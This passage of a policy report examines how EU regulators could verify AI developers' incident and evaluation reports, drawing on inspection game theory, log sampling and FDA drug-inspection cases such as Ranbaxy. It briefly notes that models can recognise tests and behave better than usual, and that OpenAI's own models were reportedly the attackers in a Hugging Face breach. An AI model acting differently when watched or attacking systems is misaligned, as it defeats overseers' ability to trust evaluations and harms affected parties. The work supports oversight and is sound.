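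Early notices will contain more mistakes. If OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack on 17 July, it would have missed that its own models were the attackers. Haste can also produce false alarms. After the SEC's four-day rule took effect, some companies filed notices under the heading for material incidents before deciding whether the incidents were material. In May 2024 a senior SEC official, Erik Gerding, asked companies to file such notices under a different heading, so that investors would not mistake the incidents for confirmed material ones.

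Washington State limits this problem by setting different rules for notifying the public and the regulator. Constangy, a law firm, says an organisation may delay its notice to consumers while it works out the scope of a breach or if the police ask it to wait, but it lists no such exception for the notice to the attorney general. The Washington State Attorney General's Office says organisations must update it on anything they did not know when the notice was due. Officials can easily correct a file, but consumers who receive a mistaken warning may cancel their cards unnecessarily.

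A company will also hesitate to report quickly if its first notice could later be used against it as an admission of wrongdoing. act legal notes that the Commission does not treat an incident report as such an admission, although it is too early to know whether that will hold in practice. The AI Office could add that it won't penalise honest mistakes in a first notice if the company corrects them promptly. To stop companies from using this to play incidents down, it should keep every version of a report and ask for an explanation when the reported harm increases.

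Penalties for late reporting should rise with each week of delay, which would remove the advantage Uber seems to have had over Booking.com. American regulators appear to be getting stricter. In *Delayed Breach Notifications Draw Intensifying Scrutiny from State Attorneys General*, Godfrey (2026) warns that a long delay may now cause an organisation as much trouble as the breach itself.

None of this works unless the authority can tell when the reporting period began. The Code requires reports to include the incident's start and end dates, but not the date of the first internal alert or the date the company became aware of its model's involvement. The AI Office can ask for both missing dates, and should do so every time. With enough reports, it could see whether companies routinely file in the last hours before a deadline, or whether the date of awareness they give always seems to fall a few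 days before the report.

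## Spot checks by the receiving authority

The dates and test results in a company's report are useful only if the company recorded them honestly. The AI Office cannot investigate every report, but spot checks may be enough. In a spot check, an authority inspects only a sample of records, systems or sites. As long as the company can't predict which ones the authority will pick, it has a reason to be careful with all of them.

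### How often to inspect

A company has little reason to report an incident that only it can see if it never expects an inspection. It will report if it expects an inspection every time, but officials then spend their time confirming honest reports. Game theorists call this problem the inspection game and worked on it in the 1960s to help plan checks on nuclear test bans.

The company in the running example loses €40m if it reports an incident and €340m if it conceals one and the concealment is discovered. Suppose the authority can collect the whole fine, and an inspection always finds a concealed incident in time to prevent harm. Each inspection costs the authority €2m, and an incident that stays hidden costs the public €20m.

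| | Company reports | Company conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Authority inspects | Company loses €40m, authority €2m | Company loses €340m, authority €2m |
| Authority does not inspect | Company loses €40m, authority nothing | Company loses nothing, public €20m |

The only stable outcome is for each side to act unpredictably, with the authority inspecting and the company concealing at rates that leave the other nothing to gain by changing. If the authority never inspects, the company conceals, so the authority should inspect. The company should then report. But once the company always reports, inspections waste money and the authority should stop, and the company conceals again.

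Concealing an incident costs the company €340m times the chance of an inspection. This equals the €40m cost of reporting when the chance is 40/340, or about 12%, the same threshold as before. Inspecting costs the authority €2m, while not inspecting costs it €20m times the chance that the company is concealing something. These costs are equal when that chance is 10%. So the authority inspects about 12% of the time, and the company conceals 10% of its incidents.

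A bigger fine doesn't reduce concealment in this game. If the fine doubles to €600m, the authority needs to inspect only about 6% of the time, so it inspects less and the company still conceals 10% of its incidents. Cheaper inspections do reduce concealment, to 5% of incidents if each inspection costs €1m.

The authority can do better still by committing in advance to an inspection rate, which game theorists call inspector leadership. If it announces that it will inspect 13% of the time and does so, concealment costs the company about €44m on average, so the company always reports. It is hard to keep inspecting when inspections never find anything, because a budget committee may well conclude that they are pointless. A rule requiring the authority to choose companies by lot would help.

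Choosing companies at random also helps an office with few inspectors. Suppose an office supervises 30 companies and can inspect five a year. If it goes in alphabetical order, 25 companies know each year that they won't be inspected. If it draws five at random, each company has a 17% chance of being inspected that year, which is above the threshold. The office must put companies back in the draw after inspecting them, or they will know they won't be inspected again for a while.

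### What a sample can catch

Suppose the company hides its incident by falsifying 10 of the 200 evaluation records behind a model report, and an official draws 20 of the 200 at random. The chance that the first record is genuine is 190/200. If it is, the chance that the second is also genuine is 189/199, and so on. Multiplying all 20 fractions gives about 34%, so the official has about a 66% chance of drawing at least one falsified record.

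| Falsified records out of 200 | Chance with 5 drawn | Chance with 20 drawn | Chance with 50 drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 10% | 25% |
| 3 | 7% | 27% | 58% |
| 10 | 23% | 66% | 95% |

A 66% chance is far above the 12% at which the company starts to report. Checking one company in five would be just enough, since 0.2 × 0.66 is about 13%, but only if the authority can collect the whole fine. At a collection rate of 0.5, it would have to check about a third of companies, and at 0.1, nearly nine in ten.

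This assumes that officials recognise every falsified record they check. If they have only a 50% chance of recognising each one, the 66% falls to about 40%, and checking one company in five is no longer enough.

A company may also need to change just one record, such as a result that would have stopped a release. An official who draws 20 records at random has only a 10% chance of finding it, so the company would take the risk even if it expected a check every year. The office should always read the few results that the release depended on and draw the rest at random.

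Sampling cannot detect records that the company leaves off the list. If it ran 205 evaluations and declared 200, an official could read all 200 without finding the five it left out. Similarly, no sample of OpenAI's formal incident reports could have turned up the RubyGems incident, because the company had not filed a report on it.

An official can partly check for evaluations missing from a model report by starting from the developer's computing records. Evaluations need computing time, so the system that assigns jobs to the developer's chips should have a record of each one. The official can draw 20 jobs from that system and ask where each appears in the report. The developer controls these records too, but it would have to falsify both the records and the report consistently.

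### What officials could check at an AI developer

| Check | What a good result shows | How a company could prepare for it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw evaluation logs | The scores in the model report match what the tests recorded | Repeat a bad test until the model passes, and keep only the last log |
| Rerun of a reported test | The model supplied gets about the same score again | Supply a different version, or safer settings than customers get |
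| Access and incident logs | Staff dealt properly with the alerts from the chosen period | Delete logs early, or close alerts with vague descriptions |
| Staff interviews | The people who did the work give the same account as the report | Choose and coach the interviewees |
| Security controls | A safeguard works on the day of the check | Tighten access just before the visit |

Access and incident logs are probably the most valuable of these, because they can reveal incidents the company never reported. An official could pick a few weeks at random and ask for every security alert from those weeks, with a note of how staff resolved it. At OpenAI, the trouble that ended in the Hugging Face breach lasted about seven weeks, from late May to mid-July. If each of those weeks left signs in the logs, an official who picked four weeks of the year at random would have had about a 45% chance of including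 at least one of them.

Reruns are easier to arrange, but the official should confirm that the model under test is the one customers use, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights. A fingerprint is a short code that anyone can compute from a file, and it changes if someone edits the file. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual, so a bad result in a rerun is stronger evidence than a good one.

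Interviews can reveal what the logs leave out, such as why an engineer dismissed an alert. But the articles on supervising general-purpose models give the AI Office no express power to question employees, so the office would depend on the company's cooperation. The office's new whistleblower tool lets employees contact it without being chosen by their employer.

### The AI Office's powers

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models come in three steps, starting with the request for information under Article 91. The request must state its purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the possible fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. So far the Commission seems to have used such requests mainly to ask companies to describe their practices, which produces another self-report. It could also use one for a spot check, by naming 20 evaluation runs and demanding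 the complete logs, though it would have to argue that it needs those logs to assess compliance.

In the second step, the AI Office tests a model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or if the office is investigating systemic risks, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards.

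The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, specifies how far this access can go. It can cover the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and can include everything the company's own employees can reach. The company must not impose technical limits that seriously hamper the evaluation. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would track what the testers do. Otherwise, the company could see the testers' questions and train its next model to answer them well.

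Corrective measures are the third step. Christoph explains that Article 93 allows the Commission to require a company to comply or to reduce a risk. If the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, publicly mentioned recalls on 11 September when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents.

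Under the July regulation, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds a likely infringement and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. A fine takes longer, because the company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if it learns that it relied on incomplete or misleading information, so a company that hid records can't be sure that the matter is over.

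### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers, so it had seen the office's earlier, more cooperative approach first-hand.

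Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked developers, among other things, how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

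Some leading developers received no safety questions in August because, Virkkunen said, the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. This saves time, but a company could avoid a formal request by being agreeable in meetings. The Commission would do better to send every developer of a systemic-risk model the same basic questions, since a false answer to a formal request carries a clear risk of a fine.

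dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had sent a further set of requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a later press report, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents is the most useful, because a company that gives a total can't easily explain away an incident that surfaces later.

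The public knows almost nothing about the answers. In early December the Commission had "only sent requests for information", according to a spokesperson quoted by Stanciuc, so it had not yet forced either company to open a model for testing over these incidents. ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 came about through negotiation.

The Commission may have to assess the companies' formal replies before it can evaluate their models under Article 92. It found their voluntary documents insufficient, but the first condition for an evaluation concerns information gathered under Article 91, so a company could argue that this finding does not satisfy it. The Commission could avoid that argument by relying on the other condition, systemic risk.

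### Premises and servers outside the EU

The AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, even if it is based outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission can therefore demand answers from a developer in San Francisco, and refusal alone can lead to a fine (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). But its officials cannot enter the developer's offices there, because international law generally forbids a government from carrying out inspections in another country without its permission.

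Even within the EU, the power to enter premises seems to cover AI systems but not general-purpose models. A system is a product built on a model, as ChatGPT is built on OpenAI's models. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, lets the AI Office make "remote or on-site inspections", according to the European Parliament, but only for AI systems in its remit. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that this remit includes systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* lists the articles on supervising general-purpose models, and no heading mentions inspecting premises.

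An official could probably visit a developer's European office to investigate its chatbot, but would have weaker grounds for asking how the company tested the underlying model. The two questions overlap, since the chatbot's safeguards depend partly on the model's training, but the company's lawyers would still contest every request about the model rather than the chatbot.

Two cases under the EU's foreign-subsidies rules show what a visit to a European office can achieve. In December 2025 Commission officials made an unannounced inspection in Ireland in a case against Temu, an online marketplace with Chinese owners. According to the law firm Sorainen (2026), the Commission has provisionally found that Temu failed to comply with several requests for documents, including some about its IT systems. In the other case, in 2024, the EU's General Court refused to suspend a demand for employees'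 emails that Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, kept on servers in China.

The Commission's best way to inspect a foreign server is to make the company provide remote access. The July regulation allows this for models, since access can extend to the hosting infrastructure. But officials in Brussels would see only what the company connected them to, and could not easily tell a working system from a copy prepared for them. The company's home government could also forbid remote access, as the US export controls of June 2026 would have done. Drug regulators have long faced a similar choice between reading a foreign factory's records and visiting it.

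### Developers' objections and practical limits

Developers can reasonably doubt that the office has the staff for this. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If ten of the 40 did nothing but spot checks, and each check took four people a month, the office could do 30 a year. It has perhaps ten developers of systemic-risk models to supervise, so it could check each one three times a year, which is respectable. The number of staff is therefore less of a problem than finding ten officials who can recognise a doctored evaluation log.

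The Commission can appoint outside experts, but Christoph warns that few independent people are qualified to evaluate frontier models. The July regulation requires the Commission to consider any contracts an expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and many of the best evaluators have worked for a developer within that time. The Commission may have to accept some of them for technical work while its own officials choose the samples and draw the conclusions.

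A structured dialogue and a formal request with a deadline both give a company time to prepare. But the office can announce a check without revealing which logs it will inspect. When a company files a model report, the office could ask for a numbered list of all its evaluation logs, with a digital fingerprint of each. Months later, it could pick 20 numbers from the list and demand those logs within two days. If the company had edited a log in the meantime, the log would no longer match its fingerprint. This doesn't catch a log that the company falsified before it made the list, but the company would have to decide what to falsify before it knew which logs the office would demand.

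Security is the developers' strongest objection. Someone could steal a model's weights from the Commission, and a company that must switch off logging loses one of its ways of detecting theft. Officials can reduce the first risk by testing the model on the company's machines instead of taking a copy. To limit the second, the regulation allows the Commission to have logging disabled only as far as the evaluation requires. It would be sensible to keep an encrypted log that the company could open only if there were signs of a break-in and the Commission agreed.

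Developers may also object to checks that aren't prompted by suspicion. They have a point about Article 92, since its conditions don't obviously allow the office to choose models for testing at random. Random requests for records under Article 91 are easier to defend, and signatories of the Code of Practice could agree to further checks. Uuk reports that a group of organisations, including the think tank The Future Society, has urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties now depend on companies' own declarations.

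Random checks will also turn up innocent mistakes. If 2% of an honest company's records contain a clerical error, a sample of 20 will include at least one about a third of the time. If the office treated every discrepancy as fraud, it would soon accuse honest companies, so it should ask for an explanation and draw a second, larger sample. Honest errors should make the model look worse about as often as better, but a company that falsifies its records has little reason to make its model look worse.

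## What drug inspections in India and China show about foreign records

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has spent decades checking what foreign companies record about their own products. More than half of the factories registered to make drugs for the American market are abroad, with the largest numbers in India and China. The FDA approves a drug largely on the manufacturer's own test results. Gary Buehler, who ran the agency's generic-drug office for ten years, acknowledged in 2009 that this "requires the ethical behavior of the applicant" (Eban, 2013, *Dirty medicine*).

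Testing a finished drug at the border can't reliably show whether the factory followed the rules, according to *Drug Safety* (Denigan-Macauley, 2019), testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. Inspectors need the factory's records, just as a regulator that has tested an AI model still needs the developer's incident logs. The FDA has no right to enter a factory in India, but it can block drugs from one that refuses to admit its inspectors.

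### How companies falsify test records

Drug regulators use "data integrity" to mean that records are complete, consistent and accurate. A laboratory must keep every result, including failures, and show who ran each test and when.

The crudest fraud is to delete the record of a failed test. A subtler one is to run an unofficial "trial" test first and start the official test only once the sample is sure to pass. The official results are then genuine, but the record leaves out the trials. Staff who skipped a six-month test can also run it later and backdate it. At one Indian plant, FDA inspectors found deleted records, trial analyses and a duplicate logbook, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation. At another, owned by Wockhardt, an employee reportedly took a stack of reports on batches that had failed inspection, replaced them with other documents and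 hid the originals in a bag (RAPS).

### Ranbaxy

In August 2004 Rajinder Kumar, head of research at Ranbaxy, then India's largest drugmaker, asked the engineer Dinesh Thakur to compare what the company had told regulators with the data it held. Thakur's team found invented results in many markets. Of 163 products approved in Brazil since 2000, Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested eight. Thakur says a company official told him that Ranbaxy took the greatest liberties where regulation was weakest and it was least likely to be caught. The official disputes this.

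Kumar told a committee of Ranbaxy's board that more than 200 products in over 40 countries relied partly on fabricated data. He resigned within two days because the directors would not act. Days later, Ranbaxy withdrew seven HIV drugs from a World Health Organization list of approved medicines and promised to retest them. Some AIDS campaigners praised the company for this. Ranbaxy had admitted to a real problem with one contractor's tests, which made it look candid while it concealed the much larger problem.

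Thakur left the company in 2005 and began emailing regulators that August. The FDA found the information credible and asked for urgent inspections in October, but it followed its usual practice for foreign factories and told Ranbaxy almost three months in advance. In January, Thakur warned the agency that senior managers were staying at the plants and producing documents for the inspectors to find.

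The inspectors still found serious violations at the Paonta Sahib plant in February 2006. Drugmakers store samples in warm conditions and test them at intervals to learn how quickly a drug degrades. Ranbaxy had kept hundreds of samples in refrigerators before testing them, without telling the FDA. In a later letter, the FDA (2009) also listed tests that Ranbaxy had run within days of each other but reported as three, six and nine months into a study. Some production records carried the signatures of employees who were not at the plant that day.

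Ranbaxy's own audit found that all 129 of the refrigerated samples it checked had met their specifications, but refrigeration would have helped them pass. The company then sent two sets of corrected reports for some of the same batches to different parts of the FDA. It disclosed to the manufacturing division that it had refrigerated samples for up to 116 days, but left this out of the reports it sent to the office that approves generic drugs.

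| Date | Event | Time since Thakur's first emails |
|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | Thakur emails regulators | – |
| February 2006 | FDA inspects Paonta Sahib | 6 months |
| September 2008 | FDA blocks imports of 30 drugs from two plants | 3 years |
| February 2009 | FDA stops its normal review of applications that rely on Paonta Sahib data | 3½ years |
| January 2012 | Court-supervised agreement restricts several plants | 6½ years |
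| May 2013 | Ranbaxy pleads guilty | 7¾ years |

FDA inspectors had passed the same plant in December 2004. Before the second inspection, which went very differently, Thakur had told the inspectors where to look. Surprise doesn't explain the difference, because Ranbaxy probably had notice of both visits.

The FDA had some excuse for moving slowly, since it needed proof that would stand up in court. But it had approved 11 of the 30 blocked drugs after Thakur first contacted it. It also let Ranbaxy launch the first generic version of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, in November 2011, and Ranbaxy sold $600 million of it in six months. According to a company insider quoted in *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling 'adulterated drugs'* (Eban, 2013), the Department of Veterans Affairs signed a large contract to buy the drug shortly before the guilty plea.

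Ranbaxy paid $500 million, including $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims (HHS OIG, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013). Prosecutors charged no executives. Thakur received about $48.6 million of the settlement (Corporate Crime Reporter, *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*).

### A contaminated drug from China

A company can also leave a problem out of its reports without forging anything. In 2018 a customer of Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese manufacturer, found a probable carcinogen in the company's valsartan, an ingredient in common blood-pressure pills. In a warning letter that November, the FDA wrote that Huahai had changed its manufacturing process in 2011 without properly assessing what impurities the change might create. An earlier customer complaint, in 2016, was about an unknown impurity.

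Huahai's own test charts showed a peak where the carcinogen would appear, but the company had not established what the peak was. An inspector who checked only whether the reported results matched the charts could have missed the problem. To find it, someone had to ask about the unexplained peak. An AI regulator could likewise ask about security alerts that a developer closed without finding a cause.

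### China's review of its own drug trials

In July 2015 China's drug regulator, the CFDA, told companies with 1,622 pending applications to check their clinical-trial data before its inspectors did. Companies withdrew 317 applications during these checks, according to the *Inspection Report for Drug Clinical Trial Data* (2016) from CFDI, the regulator's inspection centre.

On 11 November the CFDA refused the first 11 drugs after inspecting their trials. Over the next ten weeks it announced another 805 withdrawals. The prospect of an inspection had evidently influenced companies much more than the request to check their own records. But the CFDA had published its inspection criteria the day before the first refusals, so some companies may have learned only then that their data would fail.

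By the end of June 2016, companies had withdrawn 1,171 of the 1,622 applications, or 72%, and the CFDA had approved 17 (BioWorld). Some reports give a higher withdrawal rate because they leave out 193 applications exempt from the exercise, as a CFDA official did in The Pharma Letter's *China FDA official views new drug clinical trial data verification* (2016).

These withdrawals don't show that 80% of Chinese trial data was fraudulent, as some claimed. A company might withdraw because a hospital had lost old paperwork, or because the drug was no longer worth pursuing. BioSpace's *CFDA Addresses “80% of China Trials Are Based On Fraudulent Data” Story* reports that inspectors found problems in 30 of the 117 applications they had examined, or 26%. The rate for all the applications, including those withdrawn, is probably higher, because the companies with the worst data had the most reason to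 withdraw before inspection.

Some of the frauds that inspectors did find were easy to spot once they compared dates. One hospital employee had signed temperature records from January 2008 but did not start work there until August. A laboratory had supposedly finished its analysis in July 2010 on an instrument that the factory did not certify until March 2011. In other cases, the computer's automatic log contained more tests than the study report, or showed that someone had repeatedly changed the system clock.

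From March 2016, the inspection centre published the names of drugs it planned to inspect and gave companies ten working days to withdraw their applications. Companies had withdrawn 16 of the 69 listed drugs (23%) when the centre counted, before the last withdrawal period had ended. Advance notice makes fraud harder to catch, but here it also let the regulator remove weak applications without visiting hospitals.

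For a later batch of applications, the CFDA said it would name companies that voluntarily withdrew theirs but promised not to investigate them (CFDA 2017). This resembles the leniency for self-reporting that Kaplow and Shavell recommended. This approach suits drugs that patients aren't yet taking, because withdrawal prevents most of the harm. It would suit an AI incident less well, because a company can't undo a breach and the authority would still need to know how it happened.

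### How foreign inspections differ from domestic ones

In 2009 the FDA inspected 40% of American drug factories and 11% of foreign ones. By the 2023 fiscal year the difference had disappeared. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) gives the following counts by fiscal year, which runs from October to September.

| Country | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Factories subject to inspection, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
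| India | 305 | 155 | 9 | 83 | 212 | 592 |
| China | 167 | 30 | 25 | 17 | 90 | 487 |
| Germany | 69 | 12 | 1 | 14 | 20 | 195 |
| Japan | 51 | 33 | 8 | 5 | 32 | 124 |
| Canada | 70 | 28 | 0 | 30 | 33 | 130 |
| Switzerland | 29 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 37 | 77 |
| Other foreign countries | 286 | 106 | 15 | 118 | 197 | 1,158 |
| United States | 694 | 376 | 306 | 487 | 444 | 1,980 |

In 2023 the FDA carried out about 22 inspections for every 100 factories, both at home and abroad. India had 36 per 100 and China 18. Germany had only 10, but the FDA accepts European regulators' inspection reports in place of its own visits.

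The pandemic nearly stopped the FDA's foreign inspections. The agency carried out three from March to the start of October 2020, compared with more than 600 over the same months in each of the two previous years (GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022)). It relied more on video calls and documents that companies sent. Now that inspectors can travel again, the FDA plans to keep these remote reviews mainly for targeted use, so it evidently doesn't regard them as a full substitute for a visit.

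American drug factories almost never get notice of an inspection. In 2019, foreign factories generally got about 12 weeks' notice when the inspector came from the United States, as most did. Inspectors based in India gave at most five days' notice, and sometimes only 30 minutes, but they took part in just 10% of the inspections there.

US inspectors often visited two or three factories on a three-week trip, sometimes in different countries, so they had little time to follow up anything suspicious. They also usually relied on the company for translation. Denigan-Macauley's team interviewed 18 inspectors, and 14 had concerns about this. One said that translators who were also consultants could seem to be coaching the company. The FDA designed a pilot to compare its own interpreters with the companies', but told GAO in July 2025 that it could not start until it had the resources.

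The FDA also struggles to keep experienced staff. Between October 2021 and June 2024 it hired 105 people into its main pool of drug investigators and lost 105. By then, four of its seven investigator posts in India and seven of nine in China were vacant. In March 2026 the FDA told GAO it was still hiring and looking for ways to reduce the burden on investigators, who can spend up to 75% of their time travelling.

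The FDA's latest *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*, for fiscal year 2025, counts 217 inspected sites in India and 218 in China. These figures include medical-device factories and leave out visits made before a drug's approval, so they don't show whether drug inspections have recovered.

### What surprise adds

In January 2014 the FDA's India office began a pilot in which investigators gave factories a few days' notice or none. Eban reported in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the share of inspections with the most serious classification rose by almost 60%. The FDA ended the pilot in July 2015 without publicly explaining why.

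The rise of almost 60% doesn't prove that factories had been using the notice to hide things, though it is what one would expect if they had. The FDA had no comparison group, and other things were changing. It was already finding a lot of fraud before the pilot began. Gaffney (2014), in *FDA Finds Falsified Data, Serious Mold and Decaying Frogs at Pharmaceutical Company*, counted at least 12 warning letters to Indian manufacturers about falsified data since May 2013, the latest concerning an inspection in October and November 2013. Inspections in India then rose from 114 in the 2014 fiscal year to 204 in 2015, so the FDA was not visiting the same mix of factories.

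The choice of which factories to inspect can greatly change the results. During the pandemic, the FDA postponed most routine visits and concentrated on urgent cases, including plants it already suspected. The share of inspections that found serious violations rose from 13% in 2019 to 30% in 2021, but factories hadn't necessarily become worse. The choice of inspector may matter too. In June 2024, the leaders of a House committee complained of "tremendous variation in inspection outcomes" in India and China, according to Pharma Manufacturing.

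Unannounced inspections probably account for some of the increase in 2014 and 2015, but nobody can say how much, because as late as 2019 the FDA's database had no field to record whether a foreign inspection was announced in advance.

The best experimental evidence comes from hospitals and is less encouraging. Ehlers and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 23 Danish hospitals to announced or unannounced accreditation visits and found no significant difference in how many problems the visits revealed. But those inspectors were mostly checking whether staff followed routine standards, and a hospital may not be able to fix lapses in a few weeks. Advance notice should matter more when a company could use the time to forge or destroy records.

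The FDA started a better-designed pilot in India in March 2022 and later extended it to China. The agency plans about 250 unannounced inspections (no more than 72 hours' notice) and about 250 with at least eight weeks' notice. By May 2024 it had begun 114 inspections in India (94 unannounced) and 28 in China (16 unannounced). Travel restrictions, a new visa process and Chinese laws on espionage and national security had slowed the work in China.

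In the first phase in India, investigators on surprise visits twice arrived at a factory they couldn't inspect. One had closed and the other wasn't ready for an inspection. Both times they went to a different factory the next day, which partly answers the common objection that surprise visits risk wasting a long trip.

The pilot may still not show how much advance notice affects what inspectors find. Suppose announced visits find serious violations 10% of the time and unannounced visits 16%, a 60% rise. With 250 visits of each kind, the margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points, so the FDA could barely distinguish the rise from chance. For safety, the FDA also sends two investigators on unannounced visits, whereas most inspections used to have one. Unless it also sends two on announced visits, some of the extra findings may come from the second investigator.

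In January 2025 the FDA was still evaluating interim results from its pilot of unannounced foreign inspections. That May it announced that it would expand them, to end what it called a "double standard" between foreign and American manufacturers (*FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025)). A Senate spending bill for the following year included $10 million for such visits, according to Pink Sheet's *GAO Chides FDA For Prioritizing Foreign Inspections Based On Pre-approval Concerns*. The FDA was right not to wait for the pilot to finish, because a factory is supposed to follow the rules every day, and one that does loses little from a surprise visit. But the public still can't tell what the expansion has achieved, since the FDA's inspection counts for 2025 don't separate announced visits from unannounced ones.

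### Stopping drugs at the border

When FDA inspectors find serious violations abroad, the agency can issue an import alert, a notice to its staff that they may detain the factory's drugs at the border. The alert can cover one drug or everything the factory makes. The FDA can do this without collecting a fine or persuading a foreign court.

In the running example, the probability of detection had to be 100% to make a company report. The threat of losing a market worth €100m cut that to 29%, even when the authority could collect no fine. Ranbaxy had more to lose, with over $1 billion in US sales in 2012.

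Import alerts apply to particular factories, so a company can get around one by moving production. After the FDA blacklisted the Indian plant where Ranbaxy had applied to make its generic Lipitor, the company switched to a plant in the United States. The FDA allowed this because it judges applications factory by factory. Years earlier, Ranbaxy had moved production for the US market from its Dewas plant to Paonta Sahib, partly hoping that regulators wouldn't discover the old fraud.

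Drug shortages weaken the threat further. In late 2022 FDA inspectors found that staff at a plant in India owned by Intas had destroyed records. The plant made roughly half of the cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug, that American hospitals used. Intas stopped production and hospitals ran short. The FDA then allowed temporary imports from a Chinese manufacturer whose version it had not approved. In July 2023 three Republican committee leaders in the House raised these imports in a letter to the agency about its inspections in India and China (*FDA criticised over inadequate GMP Inspections in India and China*). ProPublica reported in 2025 that the FDA had exempted about 150 drugs or ingredients from import bans since 2013, often to prevent shortages.

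The exemptions may well have saved lives, but a manufacturer that expects one has less to fear. If the company in the running example sees a 50% chance that the authority will need its product too much to exclude it, its expected loss if caught falls from €100m to €50m. The probability of detection needed to deter it then rises from 29% to 44%.

### Applying this to AI developers

AI regulators should check dates, as the Chinese inspectors do. An official could ask whether an evaluation log predates the version of the model it describes, or whether the employee who signed off a test was on leave that day. These checks require the original records with their timestamps and can't be done from a summary.

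The European Commission can't surprise an AI developer by inspecting its San Francisco office, but it can demand logs at short notice. Similarly, the FDA advised its Ranbaxy inspectors in a memo to collect documents the same day they requested them, because Thakur had warned that the company forged records overnight. Ranbaxy staff reportedly aged one forged document in a steam room. An AI developer could use its own models to generate thousands of consistent false logs in an afternoon, so even a same-day deadline would work only if the developer had already given the regulator digital fingerprints of the genuine logs.

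Exclusion from the market is a powerful threat in AI too, but customs officers cannot stop a model that runs on a server abroad. The importing country's authority would have to order the developer to cut off users there. A sales ban also does not restrict a model that the developer uses only internally, such as the main model in the Hugging Face breach.

Inspection is easier with so few frontier developers. The FDA has to choose among 592 factories in India alone, whereas the AI Office could check all of its roughly ten developers every year. But ten companies are too few for a useful experiment on surprise inspections. Excluding one of them might also leave hospitals, banks and government offices without a system they depend on, much as losing the Intas plant left hospitals without cisplatin. The Commission should find out which public services could switch to another developer's model before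 it needs to threaten a developer with exclusion.

The biggest difference between drugs and AI models is how quickly the product changes. The FDA took three years after Thakur's first emails to block Ranbaxy's drugs, and the company was still selling the same drugs when the block came. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026, so a ban on one version of a model could come after the developer had replaced it.

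A better precedent for AI is the policy that the FDA applied to Ranbaxy in February 2009. The FDA had previously needed to prove fraud to block a product, but under the policy Ranbaxy had to prove that its data from Paonta Sahib was genuine before the FDA would approve a drug that relied on it. If an AI authority caught a developer falsifying records, it could likewise require outside verification of the test results for every new model until the developer had regained the authority's trust.

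## Attestation by third parties

In a third-party attestation, someone other than the company or the authority receiving its report states that they have checked a claim in the report. This suits authorities that cannot send their own inspectors to the company, and companies that would rather open their logs to one auditor than to the European Commission and 27 EU member states. An authority that demands outside verification must still decide whose to accept, and an attestation adds little to the company's own report if the company controls how the checker works.

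### How a company can influence its checker

If a company appoints its own auditor, it can choose a lenient one. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because auditors differ in how much evidence they want to see and the company can hire the one who wants the least.

An auditor paid by the company it audits may lose next year's fee if it finds a serious problem. Unpaid researchers can face the same pressure, because they need the developer's permission to access its frontier models. If the fee is very low, an auditor can make a profit only by skipping some of the work.

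Even a strict and independent checker can be misled when the company controls access. If the company selects the records, the checker can confirm every one of them and still miss an incident that those records leave out.

Companies usually want to read a draft before publication, often for good reasons, since the draft may reveal trade secrets or security flaws. But if a company removes the two worst of ten findings as confidential, the report is misleading even though every remaining sentence is true. When METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether criminals could retrain one of its open models, a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers could at least take it into account. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, in May 2026, METR got better terms from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.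 The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR published, but they had no editorial control.

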